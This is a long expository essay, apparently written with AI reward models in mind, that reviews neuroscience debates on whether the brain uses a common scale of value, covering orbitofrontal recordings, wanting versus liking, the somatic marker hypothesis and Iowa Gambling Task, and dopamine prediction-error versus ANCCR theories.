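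Recordings from single neurons avoid the averaging problem. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different juices in varying amounts. A monkey that is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice values a drop of grape juice three times as much as a drop of apple juice. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of the chosen juice, and a third group signaled which juice the monkey chose. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that this activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, so it didn't simply reflect a planned movement.

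The neurons' response to one juice also didn't depend on which other juice was available. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares this to a diner whose neurons respond to steak the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. Choices based on such fixed values can't go in circles like those in the apartment example. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai therefore count the inconsistent choices of some patients with frontal damage as support, although that evidence is mixed.

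### What else the neurons might be signaling

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think such neurons reflect a preference between the available options. If so, the brain must have already compared the options before these neurons fire, using information from another source.

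Padoa-Schioppa and Cai reply that the neurons adjust to the range of values on offer. The same firing rate can represent a fine ice cream in one setting and a fine car in another. This adjustment could have distorted choices, but *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* found that changing the range did not change preferences, which suggests that a later stage of the circuit corrects for it.

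Hayden and Niv also suggest that neurons may represent which option is present instead of how good it is. Suppose each neuron responds to three juices at three arbitrary rates. By chance, one neuron in six will fire most for the best juice and least for the worst, and another in six will do the opposite. Real recordings likewise contain some neurons whose firing rises with value, some whose firing falls as value rises, and a majority whose firing has no clear relationship to value.

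They propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen that combination. To their knowledge, nobody had done this experiment by 2021. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) did offer monkeys pairs of rewards. As the monkeys tired of one reward more than another, the neurons' responses followed the change in value. A code for preferences would change in this way, unlike a fixed code for the identity of each reward.

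### Changing choices with an electric current

Both sides agree that experimenters can measure an animal's values only through its choices. Padoa-Schioppa's group tried to get around this by changing the neurons' activity directly. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020), Ballesta, Shi and colleagues passed small currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. A current excites the neurons for both juices, because those neurons lie side by side, so in one experiment they showed the offers one at a time and stimulated during only one.

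The other experiment relied on the way neurons adjust their firing to the range of values. Suppose the full range of firing stands for 0 to 10 units of value for one juice and 0 to 4 for the other. A current that adds a tenth of the range to both adds 1 unit to the first juice and 0.4 to the second, so the monkey should choose the first more often. The monkeys' choices shifted as expected.

Attention or a habit of choosing one side wouldn't easily explain why the juice with the wider range gained. This is much better evidence for the common-currency view than a correlation, although it doesn't show that the same neurons could value juice, safety and friendship on one scale. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, later used currents of only 5 to 15 microamperes. During the second offer, when the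 monkey could first compare the two, these currents made choices less consistent without changing the relative value of the juices. Currents during the first offer didn't have this effect. This suggests that the same area also helps compare values.

Results in rodents conflict. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats chose between goods as before. Switching off the same area did disrupt a different task, so the method was working. The group had earlier found no effect from switching off another part of the orbitofrontal cortex. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that switching off the lateral orbital area made mice's choices between juices erratic. Differences between species or tasks may explain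 the conflict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that other areas also carry value signals, so even clear evidence against a role for the orbitofrontal cortex in choice wouldn't refute the common-currency hypothesis.

### Wanting without liking

Even if the brain has a common scale, the signal that makes an animal pursue something may differ from the one that makes that thing pleasant. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls these "wanting" and "liking." To measure liking in rats, he films their faces as a solution enters their mouths. Rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes, much as human babies do.

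Berridge and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' forebrains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their tongues. Berridge and Cindy Wyvell instead raised dopamine by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. When a cue for sugar appeared, these rats worked much harder to get it, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it.

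The results show that one number can't represent both wanting and liking in every case. They don't show that the two usually differ, and a facial reaction is only indirect evidence of pleasure. The value that economists infer from choices reflects wanting, a limitation that Hayden and Niv acknowledge. Reward models that learn from choices between answers have the same limitation, because a person may keep choosing answers that provoke them without enjoying any of them.

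### Are emotions built from simpler parts?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett questions whether the brain has separate circuits for emotions such as fear and anger. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain continually monitors the body, which produces a general feeling of being good or bad, calm or stirred up. The brain then uses concepts learned from past experience to interpret these sensations and prepare for what comes next. A pounding heart can be part of fear before an operation or excitement before a concert, and the same emotion can involve different bodily changes on different occasions.

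Barrett and colleagues support this view with analyses of many brain-imaging studies, which found no region that responded consistently and exclusively to one emotion. The amygdala, for example, is often active during fear, but also during other emotions and in response to anything new.

The main reply comes from researchers who stimulate animals' brains. Jaak Panksepp argued that mammals share innate circuits for emotions such as rage and fear, because stimulating particular sites deep in the brain reliably produces the matching behavior. In 2011 Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice. The mice then attacked whatever was in front of them, even an inflated glove. Neurons for mating and fighting lie close together in that area, so a brain scan could easily fail to tell them apart.

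Barrett accepts that such circuits exist but says they control actions, so a circuit for attacking isn't a circuit for anger. Animals can attack out of hunger as well as in self-defense, and angry people often don't attack anyone. The disagreement is partly about what to call an emotion. Byrnes's model could still be right if Barrett's theory is, because it needs innate circuits to produce reactions like flinching and attributes much of the rest to learning. Sutskever's suggestion that evolution gave people a set of simple emotions would be harder to defend.

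### Valence as a representation of value

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that an emotion has several parts but argues that one of them, valence, still lets people compare very different things. In *On Valence* (2023), he uses the word for the good or bad aspect that pain, joy, hunger and depression all have, whereas Byrnes uses it for a signal that keeps or discards a thought. In Carruthers's account, people making an intuitive decision imagine each option, respond to it with some degree of good or bad feeling and usually pick the one that feels best. Valence also supplies the prediction errors for learning, as when an apple tastes better than expected.

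Carruthers thinks valence represents how good or bad something is for an organism's survival and reproduction. Representing this doesn't require a concept of goodness, just as people can see that one bowl holds more apples than another without counting. Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward think instead that valence is a command about the experience itself, either "more of this!" or "less of this!"

Carruthers raises several objections to their view. If valence were a command to act, its signals should appear in brain areas that plan movements or maintain goals, but researchers find them mainly in areas such as the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum. A command to have less of an experience should also make people look away from a gruesome accident, yet many can't stop looking. Their continued looking makes sense if valence represents badness, because dangerous things are worth knowing about.

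Carruthers doesn't see Berridge's results as a problem. He thinks the brain's assessment of a situation produces valence and an urge to act separately, so an animal can feel the urge without the pleasure. Valence can then still serve as a common measure for intuitive decisions, but some behavior bypasses it. He also prefers the term "common scale" to "common currency", because largely separate networks handle good and bad feelings, even though people can weigh one against the other.

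His account of where the brain processes valence relies partly on the imaging and recordings that Hayden and Niv dispute. If he is right, valence can be wrong, like any other representation. Someone who gets sick after eating a chicken salad may feel disgusted by chicken for weeks, even if a virus caused the illness.

### What a reward model would be copying

If the common-currency view is right, a scalar reward model shares part of the brain's design, since both turn very different qualities into one number. But the hardest part is producing that number. *Under construction* points out that the theory doesn't explain how the brain assigns a value to a frosted cake. An Atari game supplies its own points, but a reward model has to work out a score from the text, and its mistakes arise in that step. So even if the brain does use a single scale, we would learn little from it about how to make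 the score accurate in unfamiliar cases.

It is also unclear which part of AI training the orbitofrontal neurons resemble. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* quotes Padoa-Schioppa as saying that, in principle, values in economic choice and values in learning theory "have nothing to do with one another." The monkeys in his experiments already know the juices and are no longer learning. Their neurons may be more like a reward model used to pick the best of several finished answers than one used to train a language model.

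If Hayden and Niv are right, a reward model summarizes choices the way an economist does. Its Bradley–Terry scores reflect anything that influenced people's choices, such as a confident tone. Hayden and Niv make the same point about people, whose preferences can change just because something drew their attention to an item.

A summary like this may be inaccurate in new situations. Suppose a rater checks accuracy first and considers tone only if both answers are accurate. On easy questions nearly all answers are accurate, so the rater mostly chooses by tone, and a reward model trained on those choices learns mainly about tone. On difficult legal questions the rater would follow the same rule and choose by accuracy, but the reward model would still favor the answer with the better tone.

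Hayden and Niv's argument is less of a challenge to using a single number as the training signal. Even GRPO, which resembles their account of policy learning, needs a reward for each attempt. They accept that adding up different kinds of future reward requires a common scale, though some algorithms need only a comparison between an outcome and the alternatives. Whether dopamine provides a single teaching signal is a separate dispute.

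In *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) draw on research on affect to argue that training on human ratings leaves the evaluation to the raters without explaining how they arrive at it, and that an aligned system would have to model people's feelings and the bodily signals behind them. As a first step, they propose modeling a tiny worm that steers by whether the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising or falling. Their research proposal doesn't yet show how to get from a worm's movements to a judgment about good advice.

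An agent with no single measure of value wouldn't necessarily be harder to exploit. A landlord who knows that renters compare rents first can lower the rent and add fees. A renter who prefers apartment B to A, C to B, and A to C might also pay a little for each swap and end up back in A with less money.

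## Do people need bodily feelings to decide well?

Damasio's theory holds that what people have learned about an option influences their decisions through the body, or through the brain's imitation of the body. Most of the evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed it because their patient EVR kept passing their laboratory tests even though he made disastrous decisions in daily life.

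### Four decks of cards

A player receives a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know when penalties will come or that the game ends after 100 cards. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the first ten cards of each deck, which give these totals:

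| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total after 8 cards | Total after 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | +$150 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | +$800 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$400 | +$250 |

Decks A and B are bad because they cost the player $250 per ten cards, while C and D earn the player $250. But deck B looks like the best of the four until its ninth card.

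In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested EVR, six patients with similar damage and 44 healthy people. Healthy players tried all four decks, favored A and B for a while and then moved to C and D. The patients started the same way but kept returning to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of whom had poor memories, played as well as the healthy group. EVR took the test four times over about seven months without improving, whereas healthy players got better with repetition.

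A large loss drove the patients away from a deck, as it did healthy players, but the patients went back after a few cards. They also did badly in a version with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, so a craving for reward couldn't explain their choices. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences of any kind.

They also argued that nobody can win this game by arithmetic. They asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to keep track of the penalties aloud, and these players still couldn't work out what each deck earned overall. Players therefore have to rely on a rough estimate, but that estimate doesn't have to be a feeling, and this experiment didn't measure any bodily reaction.

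### Choosing well before knowing why

The Iowa group next measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with 12 healthy people. The patients reacted to losses but lacked the anticipatory response that healthy players showed before a risky choice.

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) added questions to the game. The researchers stopped ten healthy players and six patients after 20 cards, and then after every ten, to ask what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, the healthy players had a hunch about the decks by card 50 and could explain it by card 80. The Iowa group reported that these players started to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before picking from the bad ones, before they had a hunch. About three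 of the ten were never able to explain the decks but still played well. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

If these findings hold, they are close to the evidence required to support Damasio's theory. A learned bodily signal would come before conscious knowledge, and knowledge wouldn't make up for a missing signal. But ten people is a small sample, and *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) reports that the difference in anticipatory sweating between good and bad decks never reached statistical significance in the 1997 data.

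### What the players knew

When a question is vague, people often leave out things they know or aren't sure of. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) therefore asked 20 students the original two questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would keep if they could have only one. The two groups played about equally well, so the detailed questions don't seem to have helped anyone learn the game.

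Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. A player can't know that deck B is bad until its first loss, so they counted a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best so far. From card 20 onward, most players knew which decks these were, and more could report it than acted on it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give estimates of wins and losses that justified the choice. Maia and McClelland (2005) later reported that at least 80% knew the $50 decks were the good ones by card 50, when, according to the Iowa group, players had their first hunches.

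Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory requires an emotional signal, conscious or not, but doesn't require players to be unaware of which choices are bad. They thought that the patients who knew which choices were bad and still made them showed why knowledge isn't enough. They also asked why, if knowledge makes healthy people sweat before bad choices, it didn't make these patients sweat too.

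Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer. The damage might cut the connections from knowledge to action and from knowledge to sweating. The patients would then lose both, even if sweating contributed nothing to the choice. Healthy players who knew the best deck and sometimes picked another may have been exploring, which is sensible for anyone unsure of the payoffs.

Since Maia and McClelland hadn't measured sweating, Fernie and Tunney repeated their experiment with 32 players and real money, and measured skin conductance. By about card 40, most players knew enough to guide their choices. They chose significantly more often from the good decks than from the bad ones only after that. Fernie and Tunney found no difference in anticipatory sweating between the decks before players had this knowledge.

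This is weaker evidence against the 1997 claim than it seems, because there was no reliable difference even after players had the knowledge, and anticipatory responses were very small throughout. An experiment that doesn't detect the signal at any stage can't establish whether it comes before or after knowledge. These results do show that people can learn to play well without a measurable difference in sweating.

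The point at which players count as knowing something also depends on how strict the researchers' test is. If one correct rating is enough, all the players who answered the detailed questions knew by about card 22. If players had to keep giving correct ratings, 80% qualified, at card 39 on average. Fernie and Tunney also describe an experiment by Persaud and colleagues in which players bet on their own choices. Judging by their bets, detailed questions made players aware of the payoffs earlier, but the questions didn't make them choose the good decks any earlier. If awareness drove the choices, we would expect the good choices to come earlier too.

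It is also unclear what a deck rating measures. Fernie and Tunney's players ranked the decks correctly but were mostly wrong about how much each one earned, and some gave the bad decks a positive average. A player who knows only that deck C is better than deck B might be reporting a gut feeling. In their 2006 review, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence point out that a label like "this one is good" would still fit the broad idea that emotion guides choice. It wouldn't fit the claim that a hidden bodily signal guides choice first.

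Maia and McClelland proposed testing whether people still choose well when their conscious minds are kept busy. If unconscious signals guide the choices, the distraction should do little harm. Hinson and colleagues had run a similar test in 2002, using a harder version of the game with only one profitable deck. According to Dunn and colleagues, players who had to hold a string of digits in memory chose worse and developed weaker anticipatory bodily responses. The bodily signal therefore seems to depend on the conscious thinking it was supposed to precede.

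### What sweating before a choice means

In the original game, the bad decks also have the largest wins and losses, so players might sweat because a lot of money is at stake, whether or not the deck is bad. Tomb and colleagues tested this in 2002 by giving the larger wins and losses to the good decks. Players still preferred the good decks, but they sweated more before choosing from them than before choosing from the bad ones.

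Damasio's group replied that a somatic marker can be positive, so a larger response before a good choice fits the theory. Maia and McClelland pointed out that skin conductance then can't show a player which deck to avoid, because it rises for both good and bad prospects. Some other bodily signal would have to carry that information, and Damasio's group hadn't identified one.

Other results reviewed by Dunn and colleagues also make the response hard to interpret:

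- Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a modified version. Only the good players showed a larger response before bad choices, although the moderate ones also learned the game.
- Suzuki and colleagues tested 40 students in Japan and found no link between anticipatory responses and the number of risky choices. People who reacted more strongly after a result learned faster.
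- In a simpler task for monkeys, the response came after the animal had made its decision, while it waited for the reward.

Part of the difference in sweating between decks could also come from timing. Players take most of their bad-deck cards early in the game, when everything is new, and people sweat less as they get used to a situation.

Studies have repeatedly found a link between sweating and good play. Nicholson, Birk and Bonanno (2021) ran two studies with varied groups of people from the community. In both, people with more bodily arousal before risky choices learned to avoid them faster. This is some of the better recent evidence for Damasio's side, but it is a correlation. Working out that deck B is dangerous might cause a player both to sweat over it and to avoid it.

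If bodily reactions guide choices in general, they should do so in other games. Rebecca Wright and Tim Rakow tried one in which players pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns points, but players lose any points they haven't banked when the balloon bursts. *An influential theory about emotion and decision-making just failed a new test* (Jarrett, 2017) describes their three studies. Players sweated more after a burst, as the theory predicts. But how much they sweated at a given moment didn't predict whether they would pump again or bank their points. Like most of this research, the studies measured only skin conductance, so they don't rule out a role for the heart or the gut.

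### Shuffling the cards

The strongest remaining evidence for the theory was that patients who knew which decks were bad kept choosing them. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, suspected that the order of the cards was responsible. In the original game, players first learn to like the bad decks, especially deck B, and then have to change their minds. Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage but kept the payoffs otherwise the same. Maia and McClelland report that patients with ventromedial damage played this version about as well as healthy people.

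This is a serious problem for the theory, because a patient without somatic markers should have trouble telling good decks from bad ones whatever order the cards come in. The result suggests instead that the patients have trouble with reversal learning, which means changing a response once it is no longer rewarded.

Simpler experiments support this. In one by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, people earned points for touching one pattern on a screen and for leaving another alone. Then the researchers reversed the rule. Patients with damage to the lower frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed, but they kept touching the first pattern. Patients who did worse at reversals tended to have more trouble in daily life.

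Bechara and colleagues accepted that some of their patients have this problem but said that the theory explains it. They argued that a person needs a signal to stop in order to abandon a habit, and that this signal is a somatic marker. They added that many patients do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice that the sorting rule has changed.

Maia and McClelland doubted both points. In the sorting test, people must switch from one feature to another, such as from color to shape, and this seems to depend on a different part of the frontal lobes. The stop signal may also never involve the body. The ventromedial region connects directly to the striatum, and damage to the part of the striatum that receives those connections also impairs reversal learning. A signal that traveled to the body and back would be slower and noisier than a direct one.

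Another explanation that doesn't involve the body is that the patients give too much weight to recent results. Bechara and colleagues cite an analysis by Julie Stout that found this pattern. Suppose a player's estimate of deck B starts at 0 and moves part of the way toward the net result of each card, as in temporal difference learning. The player draws eight winning cards, then the $1,250 loss, then four more winning cards. The next big loss is at card 14.

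| Learning rate | Estimate after 8 wins | Estimate after the loss | Estimate after 4 more wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +$57 | −$64 | −$7 |
| 0.5 | +$100 | −$525 | +$61 |

The good decks earn an average of $25 a card. The player with the higher learning rate reacts far more strongly to the loss, but after four wins it again rates deck B above the good decks, while the slower learner still avoids deck B. The faster learner's behavior matches that of the patients, who left a deck after a loss and soon came back. However, a fast learner should also struggle with the shuffled decks, so a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation if Fellows and Farah's result holds.

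Reversal learning doesn't explain all of the patients' problems either. EVR spent hours comparing restaurants, which doesn't look like a failure to give up an old habit. The Iowa Gambling Task may have measured one of his problems but not this indecision, which Sutskever found most striking.

Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and toward the sides, also play the game badly. Bechara and colleagues agree, and attribute this to poor working memory. A low score can therefore come from several faults, and isn't by itself evidence of missing feelings.

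### Healthy players and deck B

Chiu and colleagues question the original account's assumption that healthy people learn to put long-term profit ahead of immediate gain. Deck B leaves the player better off on nine of its first ten cards, so anyone who prefers frequent wins will like it even though it loses money overall. When they reanalyzed Maia and McClelland's data, they found that players tended to choose decks by how often each one won or lost. They say that 58 of the 86 articles in an earlier review fit this pattern.

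If they are right, many people with normal feelings are shortsighted, much as the patients supposedly are. An anticipatory feeling that tracked long-term results should have steered them away from deck B. But in Fernie and Tunney's experiment, players chose deck B less often than chance once they had some knowledge of the decks.

Dunn and colleagues cite a finding by the Iowa group that about 20% of healthy adults choose more from the bad decks than from the good ones. Some of these people had the usual anticipatory responses, and the Iowa group described them as risk-takers who overrode their markers. That could be true, but the group proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Most healthy adults who do badly at the game presumably manage their lives well enough, so a poor score may reveal little about how someone handles a job or a marriage.

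### Deciding with less feedback from the body

A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive fewer signals from the body. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure degenerate, so the body no longer produces its automatic reactions. In 2004, Heims and colleagues gave the gambling task to six people with this condition. Dunn and colleagues report that the patients did significantly better than the comparison group.

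If people needed bodily reactions to play the game well, the six people who had lost them should have shown at least some impairment. Small studies often miss a real impairment, but that can't explain a difference in the opposite direction. Still, six people are too few to show that losing bodily reactions improves decisions.

In 2001, North and O'Carroll tested people with spinal cord injuries at the sixth vertebra in the neck, which block much of the feeling from the body below. These people also played as well as healthy people.

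Two other results are more favorable to the theory, but both are weak. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, nerve damage that reduces signals from the body, were mildly impaired at the game. The Iowa group had published this result only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote their review. In another study, patients with epilepsy played the game with and without electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve, which carries signals from internal organs to the brain. With stimulation, their choices started out worse but improved more during the game, and there was no overall difference.

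Defenders of the theory reply that each condition leaves some routes intact, such as facial muscles and hormones in spinal injury, or sensation from the muscles in autonomic failure. They add that people who have been ill for years may have adapted, and that the brain can use the as-if loop, which imitates a bodily reaction without producing one.

The as-if loop is the most important of these replies. Bechara suggested in 2004 that it mainly serves decisions with predictable outcomes, while uncertain ones rely on the body itself. The gambling task is meant to be uncertain, so if he is right, people with autonomic failure should have done badly at it. A separate study of 15 such patients found less gray matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, regions that help represent the state of the body, so the as-if loop may also have been partly damaged in these patients.

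No experiment could block both the as-if loop and every route from the body. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the theory is difficult to disprove. If the as-if loop can always take over, the theory implies only that people need a certain kind of brain activity to decide, not that they need their bodies. Tests of bodily feedback can't settle whether people need that brain activity.

### The body, learned feelings or a region of the brain

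Part of the difficulty is that the theory has at least 38 versions, by Linquist and Bartol's count. The versions differ on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they make decisions faster or more accurate, and which stage of a decision they affect. Colombetti's two hypotheses are more useful for sorting the evidence.

Colombetti argues that the gambling task is a poor test of her specific hypothesis, which is about anticipating long-term results, and Maia and McClelland give a good reason to agree. In this game, each card's win and penalty arrive together, so no choice has a bad effect that appears only later, as taking out a loan or smoking a cigarette does. A player who thought only about the next card could still do well by estimating what each deck pays on average. The patients' failure therefore doesn't show that they are insensitive to long-term results.

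The patients made 100 choices in every game, which is evidence against a strict version of her general hypothesis, that nobody can decide without bodily states. They also avoided a deck after a large loss, which looks like a preference. A looser version could say that some bodily state must have been at work, but Colombetti objects to that vagueness.

The more modest claim that bodily reactions sometimes help people decide well remains plausible, and it fits the correlations between arousal and learning. But Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that feelings can also do harm, and that patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people in certain tasks.

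The evidence doesn't show that people need signals from the body to decide well, and the results from autonomic failure and spinal injury count against it. It is harder to say whether they need learned feelings. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, who had frontal damage and played badly despite seemingly normal emotional reactions to pictures. This suggests that normal emotional reactions aren't enough for good play, but it doesn't show that learned feelings are unnecessary, since reacting to a picture differs from expecting a loss.

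There is much better evidence that people need the ventromedial region itself, though for abandoning choices that used to pay rather than for deciding in general. Patients with damage there have trouble doing this, and some can't do it even when they know they should. They can still learn which decks are good if the cards don't mislead them at the start.

This weakens the case that emotions are the human value function, but people may still rely on learned values. A player who has never consciously felt anything about deck B must still keep some record of how it has paid, even if that record is only a tendency to choose it. We can't tell from the gambling task whether that record is a feeling.

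## Does dopamine report a single error in predicted reward?

However a player's brain records deck B, it has to revise that record as the cards turn up. The leading theory is that dopamine neurons drive these revisions by signaling a reward prediction error, the δ of temporal difference learning. If so, the brain trains its value estimates much as PPO trains a value head. Researchers now disagree about whether dopamine signals this error and whether a single number could describe what it does signal.

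### From a resemblance to a cause

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from macaque midbrains with the errors that temporal difference learning would produce. Many dopamine neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They kept their usual rate when a fully predicted reward arrived and slowed down when it didn't. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the neurons recorded in this founding paper fit this description, but many later accounts treated dopamine as one uniform signal.

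Dopamine activity may resemble an error in predicted reward without causing learning. Kamin's blocking experiment, in which rats learned nothing about a cue added to one that already predicted the outcome, suggested a way to test whether it does. Waelti and colleagues (2001) used this design with monkeys and found that dopamine neurons barely responded to juice that the first cue already predicted. If the lack of dopamine prevents learning about the added cue, supplying dopamine artificially should restore that learning.

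Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried this with rats. They taught the rats to visit a port for sugar water whenever a sound played, then added a visual cue to the sound. In one group, they used a laser to activate dopamine neurons they had made light-sensitive, for one second as the sugar arrived. When the visual cue later appeared alone, this group spent more time at the port than two control groups. One control group got the same laser pulses but had no light-sensitive neurons, and the other got the stimulation between trials. The difference was clear on the first test trial but fell just short of statistical significance over all three.

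The stimulation doesn't seem to have made the sugar more enjoyable, because rats stimulated while drinking one of two equally popular flavors didn't come to prefer it. Stimulation also slowed unlearning. When plain water replaced the sugar, control rats soon lost interest in the sound, while rats that got stimulation with the water kept visiting the port. The next day, without any stimulation, the previously stimulated rats still reached the port faster than the controls.

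The review *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes a similar result in monkeys. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the animals came to prefer a picture followed by both juice and stimulation over one followed by juice alone.

These experiments show that dopamine can cause learning at the moment when a prediction error would, but not that the brain's own dopamine signal is a prediction error. Any signal that strengthened the link between a reward and the events before it could have the same effect.

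### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed a signal of this kind in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. In their model, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor", for adjusted net contingency for causal relations), an animal that receives a reward learns what came before it, whereas in temporal difference learning it learns to predict what will follow a cue. They argue that learning backward from rewards is less demanding because rewards are much rarer than cues.

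Suppose a mouse hears 60 tones in an hour and gets 6 drops of sugar water, each shortly after a tone. Looking back from the sugar, the mouse finds that a tone came first 100% of the time, which is more often than chance would explain. To decide how eagerly to respond to the next tone, it needs the forward probability, which Bayes' rule supplies:

P(reward follows cue) = P(cue came before reward) × (rate of rewards ÷ rate of cues)

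Here the forward probability is 1 × 6/60, or 10%, so the tone predicts sugar poorly even though sugar never comes without it. In ANCCR, the mouse stores the backward probability and works out the forward one when needed. Dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Sugar is such an event from the start, and the tone becomes one once the mouse learns that it leads to sugar.

ANCCR reproduces many of the classic findings, including blocking and its reversal, so those findings can't settle which theory is right. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the theories predict different results. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core of mice, where the evidence for prediction errors is strongest. The table gives seven of the tests.

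| Test | Temporal difference prediction | ANCCR prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mice get sugar at random times | Response to sugar shrinks slightly with experience | Response grows | It grew in every mouse |
| Some drops come after a longer gap than others | Smaller response after a long gap | Larger response after a long gap | Larger |
| Delay from tone to sugar rises from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
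| The tone no longer leads to sugar | Response to the tone disappears as licking stops | Response outlasts the licking | It outlasted the licking |
| A second tone plays before the first tone's sugar arrives | Dopamine dips | A smaller rise than usual | A smaller rise |
| One cue predicts another, which predicts sugar | Response to the later cue develops first | Both responses grow together at first | They grew together |
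| Researchers suppress dopamine from the second cue until the sugar | No learned behavior, and a dip at the first cue | Slower learning, and a rise at the first cue | Every mouse learned, with a rise |

The result for random sugar is especially hard to reconcile with the usual theory, because a completely unexpected reward should produce the largest prediction error. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, which suggests that they didn't need time to discover that they liked sugar.

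The temporal difference predictions are less secure than the table suggests. They depend on how a model divides time into situations, and Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every way of doing this. In another test, they gave mice extra sugar between trials, and the response to the tone fell. A model can explain this if it assigns value to the time between trials, but not if it assigns value only to the seconds between tone and sugar. When sugar might arrive at any moment, waiting is more valuable, so the tone is less of an improvement.

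### Extra water, with and without a cue

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested this last possibility with a direct comparison. Thirsty mice learned that odor A led to water three times out of four and that odor B never did. Some of the mice then got extra water without warning, during previously blank trials. Others got the same amount of extra water, but always after a new odor, C.

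In both groups, odor A came before only half of the water rewards instead of all of them. ANCCR therefore predicts about the same drop in the dopamine response to odor A whether or not odor C announces the extra water. Temporal difference learning can predict different drops, because it treats the response to odor A as the jump in value from the moment before the odor. For example, if odor A has a value of 0.6 and waiting has a value of 0.1, the jump is 0.5. Unannounced water could arrive at any moment, which might raise the value of waiting to 0.3 and reduce the jump to 0.3. If odor C has to come first, the water is always at least a few seconds away, so the value of waiting might rise to only 0.15, for a jump of 0.45.

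The mice behaved as this version of temporal difference learning predicts. Unannounced water reduced both their licking after odor A and their dopamine response to it. Announced water did not change their licking and reduced their dopamine response much less. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none produced this pattern.

Some temporal difference models also failed to match the data. One that ignored the time between trials predicted no change in either group, and one with a perfect sense of time predicted an equal drop in both. The model that fit best assumed that the mouse increasingly believed the next trial was about to start. The researchers also trained small neural networks to predict value from only the odors and rewards, and those networks developed similar internal states without being given them. This weakens the possible objection that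 the researchers chose the belief to suit the data.

Other evidence that once seemed to favor ANCCR now fits both theories. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) showed that dopamine tracks the link between a particular cue and a particular reward. ANCCR explains these results, but Qian and colleagues found that their own models do too.

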